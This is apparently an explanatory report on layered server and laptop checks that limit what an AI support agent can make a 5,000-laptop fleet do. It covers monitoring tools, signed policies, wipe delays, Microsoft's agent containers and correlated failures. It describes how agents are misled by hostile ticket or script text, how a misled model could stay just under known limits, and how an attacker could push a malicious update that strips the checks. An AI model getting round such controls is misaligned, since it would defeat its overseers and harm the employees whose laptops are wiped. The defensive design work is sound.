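SSH, the usual way to run commands on a remote Linux machine, relies on a file on that machine that lists the public keys allowed to log in. An administrator can attach a fixed command to a key, for example to let a backup server start a backup and do nothing else. The machine then runs that command whenever someone logs in with the key and ignores any command the caller sends, according to the manual page for OpenBSD's *sshd*.

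The fixed command can still read the caller's text from the variable `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`. A company could therefore use a small program as the fixed command, which compares the text with a list and starts the matching operation. If the program passed the text to a shell instead, the caller could run anything. The caller may also be able to route network traffic through the machine unless the administrator adds the option `restrict`. By default, the file of keys is in the account's home folder, so a fixed command that can write files there could remove its own restriction. The administrator should keep the file where the account cannot write.

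Nagios, a system for monitoring servers, uses a program called NRPE to run checks on each machine. The Nagios server sends a short name such as `check_load`, and NRPE looks up the full command line in a local file. According to Nagios' *Configuring NRPE Commands To Accept Arguments*, nobody can change what such a command runs without editing that file. The drawback is that changing a warning threshold means editing the file on every machine.

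NRPE can also accept arguments from the server, but only if someone has compiled it with that feature and set `dont_blame_nrpe` to 1. NRPE's security notes describe the feature as a risk. NRPE refuses to run as root and discards arguments containing characters such as `;` and `|`. This filter misses `$(...)`, which makes the shell run a command inside an argument, so NRPE blocks it separately by default. Arch Linux's *ASA-201801-14* (2019) warns that an attacker could run arbitrary commands by passing malicious arguments, and advises administrators to leave the feature off. Nagios describes a safer variant that fixes the program and its options on the machine and accepts only values, such as thresholds of 5 and 10. This is close to a typed command, although NRPE inserts the values as plain text.

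Zabbix, another monitoring system, lets administrators write `AllowKey` and `DenyKey` rules for its endpoint agent, which applies the first rule that matches a request. Zabbix's *Restricting agent checks* shows how such rules can easily permit more than intended. If an administrator allows two files but adds no rule denying the rest, the server can still read the others. A rule that denies one file by its path does not block a request that uses a different path to the same file, such as `../../../../etc/passwd`. A rule that allows a script name followed by a wildcard also allows every argument to that script. Zabbix recommends allowing exact requests and denying everything else.

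Zabbix's endpoint agent does not log the remote commands it denies, even when remote command logging is on. That loses evidence, because a forbidden command from the company's own server suggests that someone has breached or misconfigured the server. The laptops in the example fleet should record every refusal and report it somewhere other than the management server.

Wazuh, a security-monitoring system, has a simpler local control. According to Wazuh's *Configuration*, an endpoint agent accepts commands configured on the central server only after someone sets `wazuh_command.remote_commands=1` in a file on that machine and restarts the agent. In *How to push wazuh_command.remote_commands=1 to agents from master node*, Grzegorz G. (2024) asked Wazuh's mailing list whether the server could distribute this setting. Md. Nazmur Sakib replied that it can be changed only on the endpoint, which limits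 the harm if an attacker compromises the server.

Wazuh's *Security considerations* warns that once the setting is on, anyone who can write a group's shared configuration can run commands on every endpoint in that group. Wazuh can compare a script with an expected hash, but a centrally managed group receives the hash in the same shared file as the command, so an intruder who can change the command can also change the hash.

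With the setting off, the server can still choose which files and logs the endpoint agent monitors, according to *GPO Agent install*, a discussion of deploying Wazuh. The server can also name programs to run in response to an attack, such as one that blocks an address at the firewall. istagmbh's *RUNBOOK WAZUH AGENT GROUP MANAGEMENT* notes that these programs must already be on the endpoint.

| Tool | Default | What the server can still do under a local limit |
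|---|---|---|
| SSH | A key can run any command open to its account | With a fixed command and `restrict`, start that command at any time |
| NRPE | Only commands in the machine's own file, without arguments | Start any listed command and read its output |
| Zabbix | No remote commands, but every other check | Under the default, read any file open to the endpoint agent's account |
| Wazuh | No commands configured on the server | Change what the endpoint agent monitors, and start response programs already installed there |

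A local list also needs to fail safely if it is damaged. ServiceNow's *Generate an Agent Client Collector allow list* describes a list that fails closed, so the endpoint agent runs no checks if it cannot read the list. However, administrators generate that list in ServiceNow's central console, so how well it protects endpoints from a breached server depends on who can send them a new list.

### Separating network access from privilege

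An ordinary endpoint agent talks to the network and also has the power of the system account. An attacker who exploits a bug in the code that reads messages gains that power and can skip every local rule. The company can reduce this risk by dividing the endpoint agent into two programs. A receiver talks to the management server and has almost no privileges, while an executor has the privileges but no network connection. A command would pass through them as follows:

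1. The receiver fetches the command, with its approval if it needs one, and passes the bytes to the executor through a local channel.
2. The executor reads them up to a fixed size limit and checks them against the local policy. For a wipe, it also checks the signed approval.
3. The executor starts the operation in a separate process that has only the privileges it needs.
4. The executor gives the result to the receiver, which reports it to the server.

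The policy, the approvers' public keys and the record of past commands belong to the executor's account, and the receiver cannot write to them. It also must not be able to write to the folders that contain them, because a program that can write to a folder can often replace a file inside it. Wazuh similarly recommends that administrators remove unprivileged users' write access to each script and every folder above it.

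An attacker who takes over the receiver can drop commands, repeat old ones and send malformed ones. The executor still checks every command it receives, so the attacker has no more authority on that laptop than an intruder at the management server would.

OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, divides its server in a similar way. In version 10.0, OpenSSH (2025) moved the code that authenticates users into its own program, so that it no longer shares memory with the code for the rest of the connection. The authentication code is especially exposed because strangers can reach it before logging in. In version 10.4, OpenSSH (2026) tightened its checks on the data its programs exchange, since an attacker who controls one can send false data to another.

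Version 10.4 also fixed two cases where a restriction could silently disappear. On Linux, the server used to log an error and continue if it could not turn on its sandbox, but now it stops. Its built-in file-transfer program used to discard every argument after the ninth, including any that restricted the user. The executor should likewise refuse to run commands it cannot confine and reject any policy it cannot read in full.

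Confinement works best for narrow operations. The process that collects logs needs to read three logs and write one archive, so the operating system can deny it access to the network and the employee's documents. An uninstaller may have to change files across the disk, so the operating system can block much less. A wipe has to erase everything, so confinement cannot make it safer.

The executor can still do anything on the laptop, so a serious bug in it would defeat the whole arrangement. It should therefore be small enough to review completely, and should contain neither an AI model nor a way to run arbitrary shell commands.

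### Who may change the local policy

Wazuh's setting is hard to change remotely because someone has to edit a file on each machine. With 5,000 laptops, the company would be tempted to have the management server edit the file, but an intruder on the server could then edit it too. The company needs a way to deliver new policies through the server without letting the server create or alter them.

Two administrators can sign each policy with hardware keys. These keys should be different from the ones that approve wipes. Otherwise a thief with the approval keys could also sign a policy that removes the laptops' other protections. Employees should not have administrator rights on their laptops, because malware running under such an account could edit the policy directly.

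Each signed policy contains a version number, an expiry date and the group of laptops it covers. When a policy arrives, the executor verifies both signatures and checks that the policy covers this laptop, has not expired and has a higher version number than any accepted so far. If it passes, the executor replaces the old file in a single step and saves the new version number. A power cut therefore leaves the laptop with either the complete old policy or the complete new one.

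The version number protects against rollback, in which an attacker brings back an old policy with a valid signature. Suppose policy 36 mistakenly listed the laptop's security software as removable, and policy 37 corrected this. An intruder at the server could send a saved copy of policy 36, but a laptop that has accepted 37 would reject it. If policy 37 causes trouble, the company cannot return to 36 either, so it has to sign the contents it wants as policy 38.

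An intruder can also withhold policy 38, and a signature cannot prevent that. The expiry date limits how long this works. If policies last 30 days, a laptop that has received no replacement by then could stop accepting removals and wipes but still allow restarts and log collection. The company would have to sign a policy every month even if nothing had changed.

Requiring two signatures can be slow during an attack, when the company may want to remove a dangerous permission within minutes. The laptops could accept a policy with one signature if it only removes entries from the existing lists. The executor can check this by comparing the old and new lists. But someone who stole one key could then stop the support desk from doing any work on the fleet. The laptops should always accept a policy with a higher version number and two valid signatures, so that the company can reverse such a change.

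The executor's own software needs the same protection. If the management server can install a new version without any other approval, an intruder there can replace the program that reads the policy without touching the policy itself. The executor should accept a new version only if it is signed with a key kept away from the server, and should reject older versions, which may contain bugs that have since been fixed.

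### Caps and delays in the example fleet

Capping how often a command can run limits repeated harm to one laptop. The example policy blocks a restart if the service has already restarted in the past 10 minutes, but an intruder at the server could still restart the VPN six times an hour, or 144 times a day. If each restart interrupts the employee for a minute, the employee loses more than two hours a day. Adding a cap of five restarts a day would reduce that loss to five minutes.

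The cap works less well for removals. If each laptop accepts one removal a day, the intruder needs 30 days to remove all 30 listed applications from a laptop, and the support desk will probably notice long before then. But the intruder could still remove one important application from 5,000 laptops on the first day.

A cap of one wipe per laptop does not stop an intruder from wiping every laptop. Suppose an intruder controls the management server, has stolen every key needed to approve a wipe, and sends one wipe to each of the 5,000 laptops. Each laptop finds a valid approval and has no record of an earlier wipe, so the cap permits all 5,000 wipes.

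A 24-hour delay gives the company time to respond. The executor checks the approval when it arrives, saves the wipe as pending and displays a warning. It has to check the approval's expiry time on arrival, because a 24-hour approval would otherwise expire before the wipe could run. Employees see the warning when they start work at 9:00 and call the support desk, which has until 5:00 on Tuesday to cancel the wipes.

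An intruder on the management server could withhold a cancellation, so the executor should accept a signed cancellation that reaches the laptop by another route, such as a separate website run under different accounts. A small program without privileges could fetch the cancellation, so the executor would still need no network connection. The cancellation should also suspend further wipes until the company has replaced the stolen keys. Otherwise, the intruder could start another 24-hour wait.

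Employees could also cancel the wipe on their own laptops after signing in with a password and a hardware key. This works even if the intruder has cut the laptops off from the network. A thief could cancel the wipe only if they had the password and the key as well as the laptop.

A laptop may receive the wipe command late on Friday and stay switched off all weekend. If the executor counts those hours toward the warning period, it will erase the laptop as soon as the employee opens it on Monday. The executor should display the warning for at least an hour after the laptop starts, and check for a cancellation during that time.

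If someone steals a laptop, the delay gives the thief a day to try to read its data. The company can reduce this risk by having the executor lock the laptop as soon as it accepts the wipe, and erase it a day later. If the disk is encrypted and the lock removes the decryption key from memory, a thief without the owner's credentials should find the data very hard to read.

| Local rule | Forged wipes on all 5,000 laptops | One stolen laptop |
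|---|---|---|
| One wipe per laptop per day | Every laptop loses its data | Erased at once |
| 24-hour delay, with cancellation only through the management server | Every laptop loses its data if the intruder blocks the cancellation | The thief has a day to read the data |
| 24-hour delay, with an independent way to cancel | Little or no loss if someone responds in time | The thief has a day to read the data |
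| Immediate lock, then a wipe after 24 hours, with an independent way to cancel | An outage, but little or no loss if someone responds in time | Locked at once and erased a day later |
| Confirmation by the person at the laptop | Loss only where someone confirms by mistake | Probably never erased |

For most office laptops, locking first looks like the best compromise. An intruder could still lock the whole fleet at once, so the company should keep the recovery keys for the encrypted disks somewhere the management server cannot reach. Some laptops may hold data so sensitive that the company wants to erase them immediately. If it exempts 100 laptops from the delay, the intruder in this example could erase those 100 at once, but not the other 4,900.

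Local confirmation suits less urgent work. The executor could ask the employee before removing an application, since the employee knows whether they need it that afternoon. An AI agent working at night would then have to wait until morning.

As with signed approvals, Microsoft or Apple would probably have to build the delay into the operating system's wipe function.

### Microsoft's containment for AI agents on Windows

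Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) confine AI agents that run on the Windows PC itself. A developer lists the files, applications and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, the agent cannot change its own permissions. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced MXC in June, and Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that they became generally available on 7 October.

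The lightest type, a process container, restricts AI-generated code. On Windows it uses AppContainer, an existing way to isolate applications, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. A session container gives the AI agent its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard, so it can work for long periods without access to the employee's session. Microsoft also offers containers for Linux tools and an experimental type that runs the agent in a small virtual machine. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, where every stage can otherwise run with the user's full privileges, now uses MXC to secure its node and gateway.

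MXC has three modes, which help developers find out what an AI agent needs. Enforcement mode blocks anything outside the permissions. Learning mode blocks the same actions and records them, while permissive mode records them but lets them through. If a company left an AI agent in permissive mode, it would have a record of the agent's forbidden actions, but only Windows' other controls would protect against them.

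Developers set MXC permissions, but Microsoft plans to put more of the controls under central administration.

| Setting | Who or what controls it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Files, applications and network destinations open to a container | The developer's configuration file | Available |
| A company's own restrictions on process containers | Intune | Planned |
| An identity that separates the AI agent's activity from the employee's | Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and Agent 365, its system for managing AI agents | Planned |
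| Policies for Windows 365 for Agents, which runs AI agents on separate cloud PCs | Intune | Available |
| Dynamic Permissions, which shrink or expire as an AI agent's task changes | Microsoft's central security services | Announced |

MXC would not stop a forged wipe in the example fleet, because the support agent runs elsewhere and its commands reach laptop 2214 through the endpoint agent, outside any container. MXC would be more useful if the company ran the AI agent on a Windows PC, or if the executor used a container for scripts it had to run.

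An intruder who controlled Intune could presumably loosen its planned restrictions on every PC at once. Clubic reports that the company's restrictions will apply independently of the developer's own limits, so those limits might still apply.

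## When one fault or breach defeats both checks

One intruder can defeat both checks even if the management server can't change the policy on a company's laptops. For example, the same administrator account may be able to edit the server's policy and issue replacement hardware keys to the people who sign the laptops' policy. An intruder who takes over that account could then change both policies.

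A "common cause" is a single fault, breach or mistake that defeats both checks. A breach defeats both through something they share, so the company has to find the shared part and give each check its own. Mistakes are harder to deal with, because two people who have never met can make the same error in separate programs.

### Finding the parts that both checks share

To find the parts that both checks share, the company can list everything that can change each check's answer or stop it from running, then everything that controls those things, until it reaches people and hardware. On the laptop, two administrators' hardware keys control the policy file, so the list includes the keys and whoever can replace a lost one. If the help desk replaces keys after a phone call, it belongs on the list too. Anything on both checks' lists is a shared part.

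| Shared part | How one breach reaches both checks | How to discover the sharing | What separates the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator account | The intruder relaxes the server's policy, then the laptops' | List every account that can edit, sign or switch off each policy, including through group membership | Different people in the two roles, neither able to grant the other's |
| Identity provider, the service that signs staff in | The intruder signs in as any administrator | List the systems that accept its sign-ins, and who can reset passwords or register keys | Keys for the laptops' policy that the identity provider cannot replace |
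| Signing key | The thief signs whatever both checks accept | Compare the public keys that the server and the laptops trust | A different key for each purpose, with different holders |
| Policy source | The intruder edits one file, and both policies change | Trace a rule on a laptop back to the file someone edited | Signers who compare the laptops' final policy with the previous version on a separate machine |
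| Software library | One bug makes both checks misread a command or accept a forged signature | Compare the lists of components in the two programs | Different libraries for parsing and for verifying signatures |
| Update channel | The intruder replaces the program that performs the check | List everything that can install software on a laptop with system privileges | A separate update service under different administrators |
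| Host process | Code that takes over one check can alter the other | Find the process, account and physical machine that each check uses | Separate processes and accounts, on separate machines where possible |

The identity provider is easy to overlook because staff use it for almost everything. Even an approval service with its own server and administrators may use the company's usual login page, which exposes it to the kind of account takeover discussed in the Stryker case. Hardware keys prevent this only if the identity provider can't register a new key for the same person.

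A company that buys its management server and endpoint agent from one vendor will probably get the same parsing library in both. Using a second library helps if its developers wrote it independently, but some libraries are renamed copies of others. The company also has to patch both libraries, and any difference in how they read a command can itself create a security gap. It therefore makes more sense to use a different library for a small job, such as verifying a signature, than for the whole checker.

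The management server and the approval service can also share a physical machine. If both are virtual machines on one host, the host's administrator can read their memory, including any signing key held there.

### How an update can remove the endpoint check

A management server that can replace the endpoint agent can remove its check. In a fleet without protected updates, an intruder at the server could do this as follows:

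1. The intruder takes the current endpoint agent, deletes the code that checks commands, and gives the altered program a higher version number.
2. The management server offers the program to all 5,000 laptops as a routine update.
3. Each laptop's updater downloads the program and installs it with system privileges.
4. The altered endpoint agent starts and reports that policy 37 is in force, so the support desk sees nothing unusual.
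5. The intruder sends a wipe without an approval, and every laptop runs it.

The old endpoint agent required approval for a wipe but not for an update, and an update could perform any other action, including a wipe. In the terms used earlier, if E includes installing a program of the server's choice with system privileges, E is the same as A. Kaseya's attackers exploited a similar permission by disguising their ransomware procedure as a software update.

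Signing the endpoint agent's updates with a key kept off the server closes this route, but there are usually others. The support agent's policy has no operation for installing software, but the company must still patch its laptops. If it deploys applications through the same management server, an intruder there can publish one whose installer stops the endpoint agent's service and overwrites its files. The signature check doesn't prevent this, because the installer bypasses the endpoint agent's updater.

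The company therefore has to list every program that can install or run software with system privileges. On an office laptop these may include the operating system's update service, the application deployment tool, the security software, a remote-support tool and the updaters of individual applications. For each one, the company needs to know who can choose the file it installs. If a remote-support tool has separate administrators, an attacker at least has to breach it separately. An attacker who controls the management server can use a deployment tool inside it without a second breach, so that tool's packages need the same outside signature as the endpoint agent's own updates.

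If one build system, which turns source code into finished programs, produces both the server check and the endpoint check, an intruder there can insert the same hidden exception into both. The company's staff then sign the finished programs, and every laptop accepts them. To guard against this, the company could have two people build the endpoint agent on unconnected machines and compare the files byte for byte. This works only if the build produces identical files each time, which may take some engineering.

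Even without an intruder, one faulty release can disable both checks if the company updates them on the same night. Updating the server first and a few laptops a week later leaves at least one working check at every stage and limits the kind of damage seen in the CrowdStrike outage.

### Checks that run with the same privileges

Programs that run AI agents on a user's machine often have several internal safeguards, such as a parser that rejects malformed requests, a permission gate and a sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found that every stage in such a program runs with the same privileges. A flaw in the code that loads add-ons could therefore let an attacker change the permission gate's output, or bypass the gate by calling the operating system directly.

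Running stages in the wrong order can also defeat a safeguard that works correctly. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a loader that runs an add-on's set-up code before the permission gate has examined it, and a dispatcher (the part that starts tools) that looks up a tool's path outside the sandbox meant to confine it. Testing the gate or the sandbox alone would not reveal either problem.

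To look for such flaws, the researchers built ClawAudit, a set of rules for finding dangerous patterns in source code. They wrote the rules for two analysis tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, based on 229 published security advisories about OpenClaw. They then tested the rules on 217 later advisories. With the new rules, Semgrep found 66.8% of the later flaws, compared with 21.7% using its commercial rule set. CodeQL found 75.1%, compared with 13.8% using its extended security rules.

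That is a large improvement, and a company that relies on such an agent has good reason to run this kind of audit. But the better tool still missed about 54 of 217 already published flaws. In a preliminary trial on live code, the rules also produced so many findings to sort by hand that the researchers recommend further filtering before production use. An audit can reduce the number of flaws in a process, but any that remain can still affect every check inside it.

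On the laptops, the split between receiver and executor provides that boundary. The company can confirm this by looking at which account owns each process and which files that account can write to. If the receiver and the executor both run under the system account, they provide only one check, even though they are separate programs.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Separate accounts, keys and machines don't prevent two programmers from misunderstanding the same problem. Engineers have studied this in N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately. A system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If each version fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together once in a million uses.

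Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether failures are independent. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All the students worked from one specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier project revealed ambiguities.

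Each student received 15 sets of inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. Every program then had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers used a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on one million new cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

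The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If their failures had been independent, the researchers' statistics imply that more than one program would have failed in about 126 cases. This actually happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed together.

Students at both universities had made the same kinds of mistake. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

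A server check and an endpoint check could contain a similar mistake in how they handle file paths, even if they share no code. If both checked only the text of a path and did not resolve symbolic links, they would approve the same harmful deletion.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a professor at UCLA and a leading proponent of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the programs came from a classroom exercise. They also pointed to their own six-version experiment, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

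Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which were used only to decide which programs entered the experiment. They noted that these programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

Knight and Leveson's best argument is that programs share a common failure when they fail on the same input, whatever faults cause it, because a vote compares only their outputs. They had found programs that failed together because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. Counting identical faults therefore doesn't test whether programs fail independently, and they found no test of independence in the published UCLA results.

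Better evidence came from a separate NASA-led project in which four universities produced 20 programs. A group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran 921,000 test cases and also had to reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This account of the dispute comes from Knight and Leveson, but the NASA result makes it hard to blame their finding on how they ran their experiment.

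Both experiments used small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson do not claim that their figures apply to other software or that extra versions are useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that groups of three programs from the 1986 experiment, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. Some groups were still considerably less reliable than some single programs. A second check will probably help, but a company can't calculate how much by multiplying the two checks' failure rates.

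### How hard cases raise the joint miss rate

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is likely to make any program fail, whoever wrote it.

Applied to dangerous commands, their model works as follows. Imagine every checker that competent programmers might write for the fleet, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that would miss a dangerous command x. If the company picks two of these checkers separately, the chance that both miss x is θ(x)². Averaging over all dangerous commands gives

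chance that both miss = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the rate at which both checkers would miss a command if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between commands. It is positive unless every command is equally hard, so in practice two separately written checkers will miss more commands together than independence predicts.

Suppose attackers send 10,000 dangerous commands to the fleet. For 90% of them, each check has a 1% chance of missing the command. The other 10% are well disguised, and each check has a 41% chance of missing any given one.

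| | Easy commands | Hard commands | All commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that one check misses | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Missed by the server check | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Missed by both checks | 0.9 | 168.1 | 169 |

If the two checks failed independently, both would miss 5% of 5% of the 10,000 commands, or 25. The variance of the miss probability θ is 0.0144, which adds 144 joint misses, for a total of 169. The endpoint check still stops about two-thirds of the 500 commands that the server check missed, compared with 95% under independence.

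Nearly all the dangerous commands that both checks miss are hard ones. A dangerous command that gets past the server check is probably hard, so it has a 34% chance of also getting past the endpoint check, compared with 5% for dangerous commands in general. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites estimates of 7% to 40% for the equivalent chance in redundant hardware.

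Assuming that checks fail independently can cause a far larger error when they are very reliable overall and fail only on a few kinds of input. In an invented example by Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program has a 0.58% chance of failing on a randomly chosen input. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together about 34 times in a million, but in the example they do so 3,700 times in a million.

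An intruder who chooses to send only hard commands to the example fleet gets 17% of them past both checks (41% of 41%). An intruder who tries ten different hard commands has about an 84% chance that at least one succeeds, unless somebody notices the refusals and intervenes. The 5% average miss rate is a poor guide to this risk because it depends on a mixture of easy and hard commands that an intruder has no reason to send.

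The company therefore has to measure the two checks as a pair. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 tests without a failure. The same confidence in no more than one failure in 10,000 uses requires about 46,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the much higher reliability that life-critical systems need. Even 4,600 tests without a failure would show little about an intruder unless they included the kinds of command an intruder would choose.

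### Making the checks differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both programs come from the same kind of development process. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own hard cases, so the model needs two miss rates for each command, θA and θB:

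chance that both miss = (mean of θA × mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if commands that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence predicts.

In the example fleet, suppose the endpoint check works so differently from the server check that a different 10% of commands are hard for it. It misses 41% of those and 1% of everything else, including the commands that are hard for the server check. Each check still misses 5% overall, but only nine commands in 10,000 now get past both. An intruder who sends only commands that are hard for the server check gets 0.4% of them through instead of 17%.

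Real checks are unlikely to complement each other so neatly, and Littlewood expects the covariance will usually not be negative. He argues that even then, other things being equal, using different methods should do better than drawing both components from the same population.

Writing the two checks in different programming languages may not make them different enough. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis that used specifications in three languages, but one person wrote all three, so any misunderstanding could have carried over. The fleet's two checks are more likely to have different hard cases if they use different evidence. For a request to remove an application, the server could compare the package identifier with its list, while the laptop could examine the installed program and refuse if it is running as a security service. An intruder who disguised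 the identifier would get past the server's check but would still face the laptop's, which does not use the identifier.

### Language models as authors and reviewers of checks

Cost once discouraged companies from writing the same program several times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have begun experimenting with many versions. A company could now have a model write two checkers in an afternoon. But if the same model writes both, they effectively have one author and may fail together even if they look quite different, as the students' programs did.

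Language models that judge commands as they arrive carry the same risk. Two 2026 experiments described earlier suggest that a model's errors come in clusters. Koutidis and colleagues' screening model missed 11 hostile log entries, ten of them from one collection. A second copy of that model on the laptop would probably miss most of them again. CARE's language model let through attacks that fixed rules would have refused, perhaps because the same model had written the attacks.

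Neither experiment measured how often two different models miss the same command. Models from different companies may still share errors, because they learn from much of the same public text and some also learn from other models' output. A company can test a pair by giving both models the same 1,000 dangerous commands. If each model misses 50 and their errors are independent, about two or three commands would get past both. An overlap of 17 would match the worked example, and an overlap of 50 would mean the second model caught nothing the first one missed.

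If one check is a language model, a fixed list of typed commands is a better second check than another language model. The list can't show whether a restart is sensible, but persuasive wording doesn't affect which commands it allows.

### AI advice on approvals in Intune

Intune's Change Review Agent uses a language model to review requests to run PowerShell scripts that are waiting for a second administrator's decision under Multi Admin Approval. Microsoft describes a public preview in which an administrator starts the agent manually and it assesses up to ten requests per run. It uses vulnerability data from Microsoft Defender, identity risk from Entra, and the history of similar requests in Intune.

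For each request, the agent suggests approving it, rejecting it or getting more information, but an administrator makes the decision. The agent also explains what the script is meant to do and which factors it considered.

If the approver relies on the agent's advice, an error in that advice can become a common cause of failure for both checks. Suppose the example company extended signed approvals to scripts and used this agent to help its approvers. The agent mistakes a script that deletes employees' files for a harmless one and suggests approval, so the approver signs it. The server and every laptop accept the approval because the signature is genuine.

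The advice can also repeat an earlier mistake. If an approver wrongly accepted a similar script last month, the history the agent consults now includes that decision. The script may also contain comments written to mislead the agent, just as a support ticket can mislead the AI agent that requested the script. Microsoft does not describe how the agent handles such comments.

The list of recommendations may add to the problem by showing the suggested action, such as "Approve", before the name of the request. Approvers would be more independent of the model if they recorded their own judgement before opening the suggestion. This would take longer, so the company might require it only for scripts that delete data or run on many laptops.

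### One policy for both checks, or two

If both checks use the same policy, a mistake in it can defeat both. For example, if whoever writes the policy mistakenly lists the laptops' security software as removable, both checks will allow its removal. However, a shared policy lets the company write and review each rule only once. It also makes the server and the laptops treat the same request the same way, so any difference is evidence that one copy is out of date or that somebody has changed it.

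Two separately written policies could catch that mistake, though they would also conflict on some legitimate commands. Safety engineers have handled such conflicts by choosing a safe response in advance. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg that ran two programs and switched the signals to red whenever their results differed. On the laptops, the closest equivalent is refusing the command, which works well for restarts and removals. Refusing a wipe is less clearly safe because it may leave a thief with a readable disk.

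Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether separate development is worthwhile. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch errors in the requirements. A company takes the same risk if it forbids the people writing two policies from talking to each other, because when one of them notices a missing rule, the other may not find out.

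For the example fleet, a reasonable compromise is one shared policy with a short list of extra prohibitions on the laptops. The shared policy would contain the four operations and their permitted arguments. People who had not written that policy would write the prohibitions, starting from the damage a laptop could suffer instead of the tasks the AI agent has to do. The list might forbid any command to remove security software, stop the executor or change the approvers' keys. These rules would rarely change, so keeping them consistent with the shared policy would take little work.

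The server and the endpoint could both rely on the same wrong information. If the equipment register assigned laptop 2241 to an employee who had lost laptop 2214, the ticket, the wipe request and the signed approval would all name 2241, and no rule about permitted operations would catch the error. To catch it, the approval could also name the employee, and the laptop could refuse the wipe if somebody else had been signing in to it for the past month.

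## What the second check costs

A laptop that catches more forged commands will usually refuse more genuine ones too. The company also has to keep the endpoint check running and up to date on 5,000 machines, and a fault in it could stop all of them from working.

### Refused work

Adding a second check can increase false denials, which are refusals of legitimate commands. Suppose the server check and the endpoint check each wrongly refuse 2% of legitimate commands. If their errors are independent, 96.04% of legitimate commands pass both checks (0.98 × 0.98), and 3.96% are refused. If both checks refuse the same commands, the total stays at 2%.

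With 500 legitimate commands a day, two checks with independent errors would cause about 20 false denials instead of the 10 from one check. If a technician spends ten minutes on each, the second check adds more than an hour and a half of work a day. The share of tickets affected is larger than the share of commands because the AI agent may need several commands to solve one problem. With five commands per ticket, one check interrupts 9.6% of tickets and two independent checks interrupt 18.3%.

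Independent checks help against attacks, but they also refuse more legitimate commands. Using two copies of one exact list mostly avoids this problem, because extra refusals then come only from the laptop's own rules or from an out-of-date copy.

A technician dealing with a refusal needs to know which check caused it and why. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book on secure and reliable systems, suggests varying the explanation with the caller's privileges. A caller with almost none gets a bare refusal. One with slightly more gets a token that the security team can use to look up the reason. A more privileged caller also learns how to fix the problem. The chapter limits the explanations because someone who collects enough of them can work out the policy and craft a request that gets around it.

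When a laptop in the example fleet refuses a command, it should probably give the AI agent only a brief reason, such as "Application not on the list". That reveals little, whereas a misled model that knew the exact limits could stay just under them. The laptop could include a reference number and keep the details for technicians.

### Downtime and delay

A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If a command needs two such services and their outages are independent, both are up about 99.8% of the time, so downtime rises to about 17.5 hours a year. If they always fail together, downtime stays at about 8.8 hours.

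The laptop stores its own list of permitted commands, so checking a command against the list doesn't require another service. Restarts therefore depend only on the management server and the laptop. Commands that need a signature from the approval service have more downtime than restarts do.

For wipes, the approvers' availability matters more than either service's, because two of the three approvers have to sign. If each approver is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are reachable 97.2% of the time. If each is reachable only half the time at night, the company can get two signatures only half the time. To count on being able to wipe a stolen laptop at 3:00 a.m., the company would have to pay approvers to be on call.

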